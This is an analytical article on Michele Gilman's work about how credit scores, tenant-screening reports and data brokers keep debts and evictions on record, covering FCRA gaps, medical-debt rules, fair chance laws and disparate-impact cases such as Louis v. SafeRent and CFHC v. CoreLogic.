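# Michele Gilman on regulating algorithms in credit, tenant screening and consumer data

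## Gilman's work and how debts and evictions follow people in data

Michele Gilman is a law professor at the University of Baltimore who writes about privacy, poverty and automated decision-making in the United States. Gilman writes mainly about the sale of credit scores, background reports and consumer profiles to landlords, lenders and employers, who use them to choose among applicants. Gilman argues that this trade in personal data prolongs poverty because a debt or an eviction stays in the data long after the hardship behind it has passed. Gilman also argues that the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), the 1970 federal law on consumer reports, does too little to address this problem.

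Gilman writes as a practising lawyer as well as a scholar. According to the curriculum vitae, Gilman spent a year in the voting section of the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division and has directed the law school's Civil Advocacy Clinic since 2004. Students at the clinic handle consumer, housing, employment and public-benefits cases for low-income clients. In 2019 Gilman became a faculty fellow at Data & Society, a New York research institute that studies the social effects of data and automation, and has been an affiliate there since 2020.

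Gilman began publishing op-eds on data in 2019. The Conversation, a site where academics write for general readers, published "Data Insecurity Leads to Economic Injustice" on April 30, and Jurist, a legal news site, published "Voices of the Poor Must Be Heard in the Data Privacy Debate" on May 14. In December, The Hill, a Washington political newspaper, ran Gilman's call for a privacy law that advances economic justice. Gilman wrote two more pieces for The Conversation in 2020, one about algorithms that flag welfare fraud in February and one about pandemic debt on June 1. The Hill published "A Better Prescription for Algorithms" on December 24 that year.

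Between those last two, on September 15, 2020, Data & Society published *Poverty Lawgorithms* (Gilman, 2020), a guide for lawyers with poor clients. It explains where automated systems affect a client's case in consumer, family, housing, benefits, education and employment law. In an informal national survey that Gilman cites, 45% of legal services staff were unsure whether their clients faced automated decisions, although every state uses automated systems to determine eligibility for public benefits.

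### What the companies collect and who buys it

Gilman uses the term "digital profiling" for any automated processing of personal data that evaluates people or predicts what they will do. Its products include credit scores and tenant-screening reports. The data comes from several industries.

The three national credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, keep files on how people repay their debts. Lenders send them balances, credit limits and late payments, and debt collectors send them unpaid bills. Gilman stresses that creditors and debt collectors are also the main buyers of the bureaus' reports, so the people in the files can't pressure the bureaus by taking their business elsewhere.

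A credit score condenses such a file into one number. The best known comes from the company FICO and runs from 300 to 850. According to FICO (2026), 90% of the top US lenders use its score. FICO's published weights are about 35% for payment history, about 30% for the amounts owed, especially the share of available credit in use, 15% for the length of the credit history, and 10% each for new credit and the mix of loan types. The standard score does not include income, savings or the reason for a missed payment. Gilman quotes the consumer attorney Chi Chi Wu, who says that people who fell behind because of illness or a lost job look the same in the file as people who were careless.

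Tenant-screening firms combine credit data with eviction cases and criminal records from the courts for landlords, and often add a score or a recommendation to accept or refuse the applicant. Data brokers use the widest range of sources, and Gilman's list includes public records, web browsing, store loyalty cards, license-plate readers, phone apps and location tracking. The brokers sell the resulting profiles to many industries and to government agencies, and some buyers use them to find people who might take out a payday loan, a short-term loan at very high interest.

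### From a missed rent payment to the next eviction

Suppose a tenant loses a job and misses a month's rent, and the landlord files an eviction case in the local civil court. Such filings are common. Hartley (2026), in *Preliminary Analysis*, counted 1.23 million in 2025, or about one for every 13 renter households, in the 38 city areas and 10 states that Princeton University's Eviction Lab tracks. A filing is only a claim, but the tenant's name is on the court's docket even if the tenant pays the arrears a week later or the judge dismisses the case.

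Tenant-screening firms copy those dockets and match the names to rental applicants. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group for low-income consumers, wrote in *Protecting Credit Reports During the COVID-19 Crisis* (2020) that landlords often automatically reject anyone with an eviction record, even if the case was dismissed or is years old. The FCRA generally lets a screening firm report the filing for seven years. Gilman adds that applicants may never learn why they were refused.

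The tenant now has fewer landlords to choose from. In The Conversation, Gilman writes that the likely results are homelessness and moves to less safe neighborhoods. The old landlord may also send the unpaid rent to a debt collector, and the collection account then lowers the tenant's credit score. Loans cost more, the tenant may be unable to buy a car, and some employers screen applicants with the same kind of data. All of this leaves less money for rent, which puts the tenant at greater risk of an eviction filing than before the first one.

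Evictions follow people mainly through tenant screening reports. The three national credit bureaus stopped listing civil judgments in 2017, so an eviction affects a FICO score only if unpaid rent goes to collections. Gilman's article gets this detail wrong by describing evictions as going directly into credit scores.

Gilman offers the least evidence for the last link, from worse housing to a further eviction. Court data are loosely consistent with it. In *Preliminary Analysis*, Johnson, Stojanovic and Hepburn (2025) found that, across 15 cities, the 100 buildings with the most eviction filings in each city accounted on average for about a third of its cases. A tenant whom other landlords have turned away may well end up in such a building, but filing counts cannot show whether tenants live there because of a screening report or would have lived there anyway.

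A debt-collection lawsuit also leaves a public record, which a data broker can add to a profile for a future landlord or employer. These suits begin when a bill goes unpaid and a collector takes it over and sues. According to Gilman, 70% end in a default judgment, without a trial, because the debtor does not appear in court. The collector can then garnish wages or take money from a bank account, which makes other bills harder to pay. One of Gilman's examples is a 79-year-old recovering from brain surgery, whose federal stimulus payment went to satisfy a five-year-old judgment.

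### The forecast of June 2020

Gilman wrote the article on pandemic debt when more than 41 million Americans had lost their jobs, and applied this mechanism to all of them. Gilman feared that the fallout would be "permanently embedded in these profiles", and made two predictions that can be tested. The first was "a tsunami of housing displacement" when the temporary bans on eviction ran out. The second was that the debts people were running up for food, utilities and hospital care would lower their credit scores, so that many would pay more for loans or get none.

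The eviction forecast applied only "without further legislative action", and Gilman listed extending the bans, helping with rent and prolonging unemployment insurance as steps lawmakers could take. This largely happened. The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) imposed a nationwide ban in September 2020, and Congress provided rental assistance that the Eviction Lab puts at $46.55 billion over 2021 and 2022. A low number of evictions in those years mostly shows that far fewer records were created, so it does not refute Gilman's account of how records do damage.

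The Eviction Lab's *US Eviction Filing Patterns in 2020* (2021) found that landlords filed 65% fewer eviction cases between mid-March and the end of December 2020 than in a typical year, or at least 1.55 million fewer nationwide. Over the longer period to the end of 2021, the Eviction Lab (2023) found a 57.6% reduction in 31 cities. Hepburn, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Preliminary Analysis*, called the decline the largest on record and credited legal protections and the new relief programs.

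Even so, the same figures imply that landlords in those 31 cities filed about 600,000 cases during the emergency. Each case left a court record, and the CARES Act, the relief law of March 2020, did not address eviction records. Gilman's warning was sound for these tenants, but "permanently" was too strong for anything the FCRA covers, because the seven-year rule lets a case from the summer of 2020 stay on screening reports only until the summer of 2027. The filing counts do not show how many of these tenants landlords later turned away.

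The wave of evictions that Gilman expected came late, and only in some places. Johnson and colleagues found that eviction filings in 2024 were about 4% below the pre-pandemic level, but New York City accounted for the whole reduction, and filings elsewhere were more than 6% above that level. Phoenix set a record of 86,946 filings. Hartley's count for 2025 was slightly lower again. These later cases are poor evidence for a pandemic "long tail" because they stem as much from rents and weak tenant protections as from the effects of 2020, but they still add new names to screening reports.

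Courts can limit the spread of eviction records by sealing cases. Hartley reports that the Eviction Lab's counts for Las Vegas and Minnesota were lower than the courts' totals because the courts had sealed cases. A screening firm that gathers its data the same way would presumably miss those cases too.

Gilman's forecast about credit scores was wrong, at least for the average. According to FICO, the mean score each April was 706 in 2019, 708 in 2020 and 716 in 2021, then peaked at 718 in 2023 and declined slowly to 714 in 2026. The NCLC made the same mistake, expecting "plunging credit scores for tens of millions of consumers". Both had reason to distrust the CARES Act, because it required lenders to keep reporting an account as current only if the borrower had obtained a payment arrangement before falling behind, and it did not cover debts already with collectors.

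In *More people are falling behind on debt but fewer are in collections* (2023), Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, told the radio program Marketplace that the share of consumers with debt in collections had reached historic lows. He mainly credited the stimulus payments and expanded unemployment insurance. The three-and-a-half-year suspension of federal student-loan payments also left households with cash for other bills.

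The student-loan pause postponed some of the harm rather than preventing it. Once servicers resumed reporting missed payments, delinquencies quickly appeared on credit reports. FICO (2026) counts about 3.2 million people with a recent student-loan delinquency, whose scores fell by an average of 38 points in a year. Most of that debt predates the pandemic, but the pattern is close to the one Gilman described, in which an interruption in people's finances leaves a lasting entry in their credit files.

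The national average score is also a poor test of Gilman's claim about people "on the country's economic fringes", because it leaves out everyone without a score and can rise while the worst-off stand still. About one in ten scored consumers was below 550 in April 2026. FICO found that the average among 18-to-29-year-olds had risen by 17 points since 2019, with more people in both the high and the low ranges and fewer in the middle. The wider picture in mid-2026 is mixed as well. According to New York Fed data summarized in *New York Fed finds credit card and auto loan delinquencies remain elevated* (Revell, 2026), 4.7% of consumer debt was delinquent, an improvement overall, but delinquencies on credit cards and car loans were still high.

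### Medical debt

Gilman expected hospital bills to cause much of the damage. Inpatient treatment for COVID-19 cost between $20,000 and $70,000, and medical bills were already the most common kind of debt in collections. Yet the biggest change in credit reports has been a decline in medical debt. The share of consumers with medical debt in collections fell from 16.0% in August 2018 to 12.6% in February 2022 and 5.0% in August 2023, according to Urban Institute figures reported by AJMC, a managed-care journal.

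Most of the second drop came from a change in what the bureaus report. In 2022 the three companies agreed to remove medical debts that people had paid, to wait a year before listing new ones and, from the spring of 2023, to leave out any under $500. Patients still owed the unpaid debts that the bureaus left out. Duarte, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) estimated that credit reports listed $69 billion in medical collections in 2022, with debts under $500 making up nearly a fifth of the total. The policy therefore cleared many people's files but left most of the dollar amount on record.

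The effect of a medical collection on a person's credit score is less clear than Gilman's article suggests. In *Paid and Low-Balance Medical Collections on Consumer Credit Reports*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that scores fell by an average of 12 to 17 points in the quarter when the debt appeared. But these people's scores had averaged only 573 the quarter before, compared with a national average of 714. Most of them already had poor credit when the medical debt was reported, which fits a pattern of accumulating hardship better than one of a single bill ruining a good record.

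In January 2025 the CFPB went further than the credit bureaus had, issuing a rule that barred them from including any medical debt in reports to creditors and barred creditors from considering it. The CFPB expected the rule to remove about $49 billion in bills from the reports of some 15 million people, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Biden-era medical debt rule scrapped*. Industry groups sued in Texas. After the change of administration, the CFPB joined the plaintiffs in asking the court to strike down the rule, and Judge Sean Jordan did so on July 11, 2025. In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas reasoned that the FCRA itself permits consumer reporting agencies to report medical debt, provided that codes conceal the private medical details, and permits creditors to use it, so the CFPB could not prohibit either by rule.

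The remaining legal limits on medical debt in credit reports come from the states. NCLC (2025), a survey updated in September 2026, lists fifteen states and the District of Columbia that restrict it, and cites Urban Institute data showing little or none left on reports in many of those states. It is uncertain whether these laws will last. In 2022 a federal appeals court upheld Maine's restrictions, rejecting the claim that the FCRA overrides them. The CFPB took the opposite view in October 2025, in an interpretation that does not bind the courts, and in August 2026 a federal judge in Texas held that the FCRA overrides a Texas law on surprise medical bills. About 15 million people still have medical debt on their reports. In states without such a law, only the bureaus' voluntary policy keeps smaller debts off.

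## The Fair Credit Reporting Act and what it leaves unprotected

In the 2020 guide for poverty lawyers, Gilman describes consumers' rights under the FCRA as "straightforward, if inadequate". Most of these rights help a person find and correct an error only after a landlord, lender or employer has acted on it.

The Act applies to consumer reports, which it defines broadly. A consumer report can contain anything that bears on a person's creditworthiness, character, reputation or "mode of living", as long as its purpose is to help someone decide on credit, insurance, employment or certain other kinds of eligibility. Tenant-screening firms are therefore consumer reporting agencies, just as Equifax is. They may sell a report only to a buyer with a purpose the Act permits, such as a landlord considering an application.

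A consumer reporting agency must "follow reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". A false report therefore does not violate this duty if the agency took reasonable care. Agencies can report eviction filings and most other negative items for only seven years, but they can report criminal convictions indefinitely.

The other duties begin after someone uses the report. A landlord who refuses an applicant or offers worse terms because of a report must send an adverse action notice, which identifies the company that supplied the report and explains the right to dispute it. The applicant can dispute inaccurate or incomplete information and sue a company that negligently or willfully fails to meet its obligations.

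### The case of Samantha Johnson

In *The Impact of Proptech and the Datafication of Real Estate*, Gilman recounts the case of Samantha Johnson, a renter in a 2020 investigation of tenant screening by The New York Times and The Markup, a news site that covers technology. Johnson's screening report contained the criminal records of five other women with the same name. The screening company attached these records to her even where the middle name, race and date of birth were different. The report listed convictions for burglary, domestic assault, selling drugs and lying to a police officer. None of them was Johnson's, but landlords repeatedly turned her down.

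The rule on permissible purposes did not help Johnson, because landlords are entitled to buy reports on applicants. The seven-year limit did not help either, because it does not apply to convictions.

The accuracy duty should have protected her, since comparing birth dates would have ruled out women born on other days. But the Act does not specify how a company must match records to people, and according to The Markup's *An Algorithm Can Deny You Housing* (2020), the screening industry has no uniform standard either. After a settlement with 31 state attorneys general, the three national credit bureaus agreed in 2017 to match records by name, address and either Social Security number or date of birth. Some screening firms instead ran "wild-card" searches, which return every name that starts with the same few letters. One firm's search for Terrence Enright returned the eviction record of a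 Teri Enwright in another state.

Johnson could do little until a landlord had refused her. There are an estimated 2,000 screening companies, so no renter can check every file in advance. The adverse action notice names the company, but the landlord does not have to provide the report, so the applicant must request it, find the errors and dispute them. The company then has 30 days to respond, and by then the landlord may have rented the apartment to someone else. A successful dispute corrects only that company's file, and the next landlord may use another firm whose search returns the same five women.

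A lawsuit takes even longer, too long to secure the apartment, but it can bring the renter compensation and give the company a reason to match records more carefully. The Markup found that screening companies almost always settle these suits, and plaintiffs' lawyers said the companies typically insist on a nondisclosure agreement. Other renters therefore learn little from the cases.

The frequency of such mistakes is not publicly known. The industry's trade group, the Consumer Data Industry Association (CDIA), told The Markup that the errors in the investigation were not evidence of systemic problems. The Markup could not check this because screening companies do not provide their error rates. Its evidence was about 150 lawsuits, all brought by people who had discovered an error. These cases show how reports go wrong but not how often, so they cannot establish the "industry-wide sloppiness"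 Gilman describes.

Gilman also cites figures from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the FCRA alongside the CFPB. The figures show that one in five Americans has an error on a credit report, and one in twenty has an error serious enough to cause a refusal or a higher price. But the FTC published them in 2012, before the bureaus adopted their matching rule, and they do not cover tenant screening.

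### Problems that accuracy rules do not solve

Johnson had a strong claim under the Act because her report was false. Other people have no such claim, either because the Act may not cover the company that holds their data or because the damaging information is true.

Data brokers are the main example of companies the Act may not cover. Whether a profile counts as a consumer report depends on the purpose of the sale, so the Act can cover a profile when a broker sells it for choosing tenants but not when the broker sells the same profile for advertising. Gilman notes that several brokers have persuaded courts that the Act did not apply to them, even though they were active in areas it covers. However, a broker outside the Act may lose the protection it gives covered companies against many state-law claims, including defamation and invasion of privacy.

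In December 2024 the CFPB proposed a rule to bring more data brokers under the Act. The rule would have made companies that sell people's financial records meet the Act's accuracy and transparency requirements, according to Consumer Reports' *CFPB withdraws proposed rule that would have prevented data brokers from selling*. Brokers objected that the Act does not currently cover them, American Banker's *CFPB kills proposal to rein in data brokers* reported.

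The agency withdrew the proposal on May 15, 2025, after the change of administration. In its notice, *Protecting Americans From Harmful Data Broker Practices (Regulation V)* (2025), the CFPB said that the proposal no longer matched its interpretation of the Act or its policy goals, and that commenters had questioned its legal authority. CDIA (2025) welcomed the decision and argued that the proposal did not fit the plain text of the FCRA. The withdrawal did not change the statute, so people can still sue a broker that sells profiles for tenant selection, but they have to convince a court that the Act applies.

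An unexplained score gives an applicant little to dispute, unlike a specific fact in a report. ProPublica's *How your shadow credit score could decide whether you get an apartment* describes a renter named Fuller, who received a form from the screening company RentGrow with the "credit history" box highlighted and no further explanation, and could not tell which entry had caused the refusal. Gilman argues that unexplained scores also let landlords disclaim responsibility for errors and bias. In April 2024 the federal housing department recommended that landlords choose screening services that give clear and specific reasons for denials, but the guidance is no longer on its website.

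Eviction records are often incomplete. Some court dockets show that a landlord filed a case but not how it ended, so a report based on them can omit that the tenant won. The tenant can dispute the entry as incomplete, but adding the outcome may not change the landlord's mind. The founder of one screening company told The New York Times in 2006 that owners see any tenant whose dispute reached court "as a pain", whatever the reason or result.

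The Act does even less about records that are complete and correct. In the guide, Gilman quotes the legal scholars Pauline Kim and Erika Hanson, who wrote that it places "very few substantive limits" on the information companies can collect or disclose. A renter with one accurately reported eviction filing can receive every notice on time and still be unable to find an apartment. Of the Act's weaknesses, this one matters most to Gilman's argument about poverty, because better matching would not help that renter. The seven-year limit eventually offers some relief, but brokers the Act does not cover may keep copies of the filing.

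### Federal enforcement

The FTC has reached several settlements with tenant-screening companies. In 2018 one company paid $3 million after carelessly matching applicants to criminal records of people with similar names and birth dates. In 2020 AppFolio agreed to pay $4.25 million to settle FTC allegations that it had reported outdated records and had no reasonable procedures for checking the criminal and eviction records it bought from another vendor. In 2023 the credit bureau Trans Union agreed to pay $15 million to settle charges by the FTC and the CFPB that it had failed to ensure the accuracy of its tenant-screening reports.

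The allegations make the CDIA's denial of systemic problems harder to accept because they concerned the companies' procedures, which affect many reports at once. But a settlement is not a court finding, and three cases cannot show how common errors are in an industry of this size.

Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, dissented from the AppFolio settlement because it did not compensate victims and because the FTC had not referred the case to the Justice Department for a fair housing investigation.

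Gilman doubts that the FTC can police the industry, because only about fifty of its staff work on privacy, while the British data protection authority has more than 700 employees. The comparison leaves out the CFPB, and both figures come from a 2019 source, but the FTC has since cut its staff under the second Trump administration.

The CFPB has done little to make up for this. *The Trump Administration’s Plan for Protecting Consumers?* (Kroll, 2026) counted one enforcement action between President Trump's return to office and August 2026, which ended with a penalty of $1. In the same period, the agency dismissed, terminated or resolved dozens of cases from earlier administrations. Complaints rose from 3.2 million in 2024 to 6.6 million in 2025. According to *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (Berry, 2026), the agency blames abuse by credit-repair firms and social media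 influencers and is overhauling its complaint portal. The increase is therefore poor evidence that credit reports have become less accurate.

The FTC remains active in the rental market. In November 2026, it announced that it and four states had accused Progress Residential, the country's largest manager of single-family rental homes, of charging hidden fees (FTC, 2026). That case concerns prices, not screening. Because the CFPB is largely inactive, renters with faulty reports depend more on private lawsuits and state law.

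### State and local laws

Some state and local laws can protect tenants before a landlord refuses them. Gilman surveys three approaches, but most jurisdictions have adopted none.

Every state allows people to seal or expunge some criminal records, and a few states and cities do the same for eviction records. Sealing removes a case from public view, but screening firms and brokers may already have copied it. Gilman considers continuing to report an expunged record a violation of the accuracy duty, but such violations are hard to discover. The lawyer Sharon Dietrich tells clients to think of expunged cases as "ants in their kitchen", because a few may turn up later. Pennsylvania's courts address this with contracts that require companies buying court records in bulk to keep them up to date and submit to audits. Minnesota has a similar system, and Gilman recommends the approach for the whole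 country.

Several cities have passed "fair chance" laws that bar landlords from considering certain criminal records, such as old ones or arrests that did not lead to a conviction. In 2021 New Jersey became the first state to prohibit housing providers from asking about criminal history on rental applications.

Some jurisdictions require landlords to accept portable screening reports. The tenant gets one verified report from a screening company and shows it to each landlord, instead of paying $20 to $40 for every application. The tenant can also check the report before any landlord sees it. That check would probably have helped Johnson more than any of her rights under the FCRA, but it would not help someone who really had been evicted. Gilman worries that such laws may validate screening reports as a way of choosing tenants. That risk seems modest, since by her figure nine in ten landlords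 already buy them.

The FCRA also preempts, or overrides, state laws on some subjects. The main dispute is about a clause that bars states from regulating "any subject matter regulated under" the FCRA's section on the contents of consumer reports, which deals mostly with time limits. In 2022 the CFPB interpreted the clause narrowly, to mean that a state could not change the seven-year limit but could keep whole categories of information off reports, including medical debt, arrest records and rental information.

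The CFPB withdrew this interpretation in May 2025 and replaced it in October with the opposite view. CFPB's *Fair Credit Reporting Act; Preemption of State Laws* (2025) argues that Congress wanted a single national system and that states may not regulate the contents of reports at all. The agency argues that the narrow reading makes little sense because it would let a state ban medical debt from reports altogether but not limit its reporting to a single day. It also warns that if lenders cannot identify the riskiest borrowers, reliable borrowers could subsidize them.

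The new interpretation does not bind the courts, and the CFPB acknowledges that three federal appeals courts have read the Act's preemption clauses more narrowly. One of those courts upheld Maine's limits on reporting medical debt. NCLC, a consumer group, cites that court's reasoning in *What the CFPB’s Recent FCRA Preemption Guidance Gets Wrong*: Congress could easily have preempted all state laws on the contents of reports if it had wanted to. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, counters that the 2025 Texas ruling against the CFPB's medical-debt rule casts doubt on similar state laws.

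For tenants, much depends on whether a law regulates reporting agencies or landlords. NCLC explains that the disputed clause applies to what agencies put in reports. Landlords' use of reports falls under a different section, where the FCRA sets a minimum and states can generally go further. Colorado's ban on reporting sealed, expunged and non-conviction records is therefore vulnerable if courts accept the CFPB's view, while a law that forbids landlords to consider old evictions is much safer.

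### The Minneapolis experiment and the case for screening

Minneapolis has had a law of this safer kind since June 2020. Landlords there may not use credit scores, and they may not use evictions or misdemeanors more than three years old or felonies more than seven years old. The economists Marina Mileo Gorzig and Deborah Rho tested whether the law affected racial discrimination. In the six months before and six months after it took effect, they sent fictitious emails to more than 6,700 rental listings in Minneapolis and in St. Paul, a similar market without the new rules. The senders' names suggested they were white, Black or Somali American.

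*Unintended consequences of limiting rental screening* (McKay and Leo, 2023) reports that in Minneapolis, positive replies about homes with two or more bedrooms became less common for Black and Somali names and more common for white names. St. Paul did not show the same pattern. The final version of the paper, *The impact of renter protection policies on rental housing discrimination* (Gorzig and Rho, 2026), appeared in an economics journal in January. An earlier version, *The Impact of Limiting Applicant Information on Rental Housing Discrimination*, found the largest increases in discrimination for male applicants, larger units and historically Black neighborhoods. The likely explanation is that landlords who cannot check an applicant's record guess at it from the name.

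This is a serious warning about fair chance laws, but it does not show that the Minneapolis law made renters worse off overall. The experiment measured replies to a first email, not who got a lease, so it could not detect whether the law helped some tenants with old evictions or low credit scores find housing.

The second half of the experiment also fell during the pandemic, which complicates the results. Arefeva, Jowers and colleagues (2024), in *Discrimination During Eviction Moratoria*, sent more than 25,000 rental inquiries across the country and found that property managers discriminated more against minority renters while states had suspended evictions. The comparison with St. Paul should account for this, since both cities are in Minnesota, unless landlords in the two cities reacted differently. There has been little research on how fair chance laws work, according to a Vox story excerpted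 in University of St. Thomas' *In the News*.

Both experiments give some support to landlords' case for screening. A landlord whose tenant stops paying has to go to court to get the property back, so choosing the right tenant matters a great deal. Landlords who lose access to records still try to judge the risk, and may discriminate more in doing so.

That argument holds only to the extent that the records predict who will pay the rent and keep to the lease. Gilman finds little evidence that they do, and cites a 2017 article by Rebecca Walter, Jill Viglione and Marie Skubak Tillyer, who found nothing to suggest that people with a criminal background make bad tenants. Unpaid rent is a more plausible warning sign than an old arrest, so landlords probably have a better case for checking how past tenancies ended than for checking criminal records. But they would need to know the outcome of an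 eviction case, which many screening reports leave out.

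## Discrimination by race and poverty in credit and tenant scores

Gilman argues that screening would be unfair even if every record were correct, because accurate records still reflect past discrimination. In the article on proptech, Gilman describes a loop in which past exclusion shapes people's records, the records determine their scores, and low scores exclude the same people again.

The loop begins with housing. In the 1930s, federal agencies rated neighborhoods for lending risk and classed Black neighborhoods as the riskiest. Private lenders copied this practice, known as redlining. Many white families bought suburban houses while Black families kept renting. Today about 45% of Black households own their homes, compared with nearly 74% of white households.

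Gilman cites research by Peter Hepburn, Renee Louis and Matthew Desmond on why Black and Latino renters face eviction more often. Rent takes a larger share of their income, their earnings fluctuate more and they have less to fall back on. Landlords are also slower to file for eviction against white tenants. An eviction record can therefore be accurate and still reflect a landlord's discrimination. Arrest records raise a similar problem, since police arrest Black Americans at twice the rate of white Americans and most criminal records are for arrests that never led to a conviction.

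The records then feed into scores. Mortgage payments build a credit history, but traditional scores leave out rent paid on time. Gilman cites figures showing that about half of white households had a credit score above 700, compared with 20.6% of Black households. In *A Home for Digital Equity*, Humber (2023) calls the result in rental housing "algorithmic redlining", because screening tools draw on records from the institutions that created the inequality.

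The last step, in which refusals and more expensive loans further damage the record, is the hardest to prove. Gaps in average scores also reflect current differences in income and savings, so they cannot show how much later hardship the refusals cause.

The argument applies even to scores that predict well. A score could be equally accurate for Black and white applicants, and lenders using it could still reject more Black applicants because past discrimination left them with less money. A lender can reply that it did not cause that gap and should not have to absorb the losses. Better prediction would not settle much of this dispute, which is about who should bear the financial losses from past discrimination.

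### People without a score

Scoring also excludes people with too little credit history. Gilman writes that 11% of American adults are credit invisible, meaning they have no file at a national credit bureau, and that another 8.3% have a file too thin to score. Both figures come from a 2015 CFPB study of 2010 data.

In June 2025, just after Gilman's article appeared, the CFPB corrected the first figure, the 11% share for 2010, to 5.8%. It estimated that the share had fallen to 2.7%, or about 7 million adults, by 2020. People whose credit files are too thin to score now appear to outnumber those with no file, and they face much the same obstacle.

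Gilman also writes that almost 45% of adults in low-income neighborhoods were credit invisible or unscorable, compared with 4% in high-income neighborhoods. But the 4% counts only adults who were credit invisible. Including those with unscorable files raises it to about 9%, which is still far below the rate in low-income neighborhoods.

### Evidence from mortgage lending

Gilman's starkest figures on lending come from an analysis of mortgage denials that The Markup published in August 2021. Its reporters examined more than two million applications for conventional home loans from 2019 and used statistical controls to compare applicants with similar incomes, debts and loan sizes. Lenders were 40% to 80% more likely to turn down people of color than similar white applicants, with the largest gap for Black applicants. These percentages are relative, so if lenders refused 5 in 100 white applicants,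 an 80% higher rate would mean refusing 9 in 100 similar Black applicants.

Lenders' trade groups objected that The Markup's analysis left out credit scores, which the government withholds from the public data. The omission is serious because average scores differ so much by race. Without the scores, the analysis cannot distinguish a lender that treats equally qualified people differently from one that applies the same cutoff to everyone. The objection weakens Gilman's wider argument less, because the loop would cause even a uniform cutoff to exclude more Black applicants.

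Robert Bartlett, Adair Morse, Richard Stanton and Nancy Wallace separated price discrimination from credit risk by studying mortgages guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that take on the risk of default. The companies charge the lender a fee that depends on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value. Two borrowers in the same fee category therefore pose the same credit risk to the lender, so credit risk can't explain a difference in their interest rates.

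Researchers quoted by Gilman found that Black and Latino borrowers paid higher rates on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans than white borrowers in the same position. They estimated the extra cost across these loans and loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) at more than $450 million a year. Online lenders that set prices by algorithm showed similar gaps on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans, but smaller ones on FHA loans. Gilman quotes the researchers' conclusion that algorithmic lending is "insufficient to eliminate discrimination in loan pricing". Borrowers can accept a higher rate in exchange for lower upfront fees, so the gap in rates may overstate the gap in total cost.

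Andreas Fuster, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tarun Ramadorai and Ansgar Walther studied who would gain if lenders adopted better prediction methods. Using data on close to ten million US mortgages from 2009 to 2013, they predicted defaults with a standard statistical model and with machine learning, which can find more complicated patterns. Switching to machine learning lowered the predicted risk of default for a larger share of White and Asian American borrowers than of Black and Latino borrowers.

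Gilman warns that algorithms can infer race from a zip code, a surname or a college. Fuster and his co-authors, however, traced most of the change to the more flexible use of ordinary financial information, so removing proxies for race would leave much of the gap in place. Their result comes from a simulation of how lenders might use the new predictions, and it does not show how any actual lender treated applicants.

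Companies that lend through such systems, often called fintech lenders, now issue about 14% of mortgages. Gilman calls their record mixed. Some evidence suggests that they can extend credit to people with low scores, but other studies find that they favor creditworthy borrowers more than traditional lenders do. A research review by Tobias Berg, Fuster and Manju Puri concluded that most people who borrowed from fintech lenders could probably have borrowed elsewhere. Studies in Britain and India had more favorable findings.

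### Disparate impact and two tenant-screening cases

None of these patterns requires a lender or landlord to intend discrimination, so the main legal remedy is a disparate impact claim, which rests on a rule's unequal effects. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, described how such a claim works under the Fair Housing Act, the 1968 law against housing discrimination, in the Second Circuit's *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026):

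1. The plaintiff must show that a specific practice caused, or predictably will cause, a discriminatory effect on a protected group.
2. The defendant can then show that the practice is necessary for a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that another practice would serve the same interest with a less discriminatory effect.

Mary Louis, a renter in Massachusetts, had sixteen years of on-time rent payments and a housing voucher, a public subsidy that pays part of the rent. A landlord still refused her because of a low score from the screening company SafeRent. In *Louis v. SafeRent*, she alleged that the score's reliance on credit history discriminated against voucher holders, who are disproportionately Black and Hispanic.

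To establish the effect, the plaintiffs needed to connect the scores to refusals of Black and Hispanic applicants. SafeRent could have answered that landlords have a legitimate interest in avoiding unpaid rent and that credit history helps predict it. The plaintiffs could offer an obvious alternative, a score that counted the voucher and past rent payments. That score would probably also have served the landlords' interest better, since a voucher guarantees part of the rent.

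No court decided those questions, so other renters have no ruling to rely on. SafeRent settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million and agreed to stop scoring applicants with vouchers.

*Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic* produced a ruling against the renter, Carmen Arroyo. She wanted to move to a larger apartment in the same building so that her son Mikhail, who had suffered a brain injury, could live with her. The building's manager, WinnResidential, refused Mikhail after CoreLogic's screening product, CrimSAFE, reported a criminal record. Gilman describes the record as a dismissed shoplifting arrest, but according to the Second Circuit, the charge was still pending when WinnResidential refused him in April 2016. Arroyo learned a year later that the charge had been withdrawn. After a hearing before the state's human rights commission, WinnResidential let him move in.

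Arroyo and the housing center sued CoreLogic, arguing that screening by criminal record disproportionately excluded Hispanic and Black applicants. In 2023 the trial court held that the Fair Housing Act did not apply to the company, because the landlord made the decision. The Second Circuit rejected that reasoning on February 20, 2026 but upheld the result. It held that the Act exempts no class of defendants, so a screening company can be liable, but only if its conduct is directly connected to the refusal.

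The judges found no such connection. WinnResidential had chosen which offenses CrimSAFE would look for and how far back, kept the details from its leasing staff, and made the final decision. CoreLogic could have left old records and mere charges out of its database, but the court would not hold it liable for supplying information that federal law allows it to report.

WinnResidential told the human rights commission that it did not know the facts behind its applicants' criminal records because it had "trust" in CoreLogic's reports. CoreLogic, in turn, cited the landlord's control in court. Both responses fit Gilman's concern that automated screening lets everyone disclaim responsibility.

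The decision leaves more room for a claim like Louis's. CrimSAFE filtered records by the landlord's criteria, whereas the SafeRent score depended on how the company weighed an applicant's history. (SafeRent is the later name of the CoreLogic business.) A renter refused over such a score can argue more plausibly that the company's choices caused the refusal, though the company can still respond that the landlord made the final decision.

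The Second Circuit also dismissed the housing center's claim, holding that an advocacy group cannot gain the right to sue by spending money to oppose a company. This holding may matter as much as the ruling on causation, because proving a disparate impact takes data and statistical experts, which few rejected tenants can pay for alone.

Gilman also expects claims against algorithmic lenders to be difficult because the more accurately a model predicts default, the more easily the lender can defend it as a business necessity. The lender's own records do make it possible to test the model for unequal effects. As of Gilman's 2025 article, courts had not yet applied the disparate impact test to fintech lending.

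### Federal policy in 2025 and 2026

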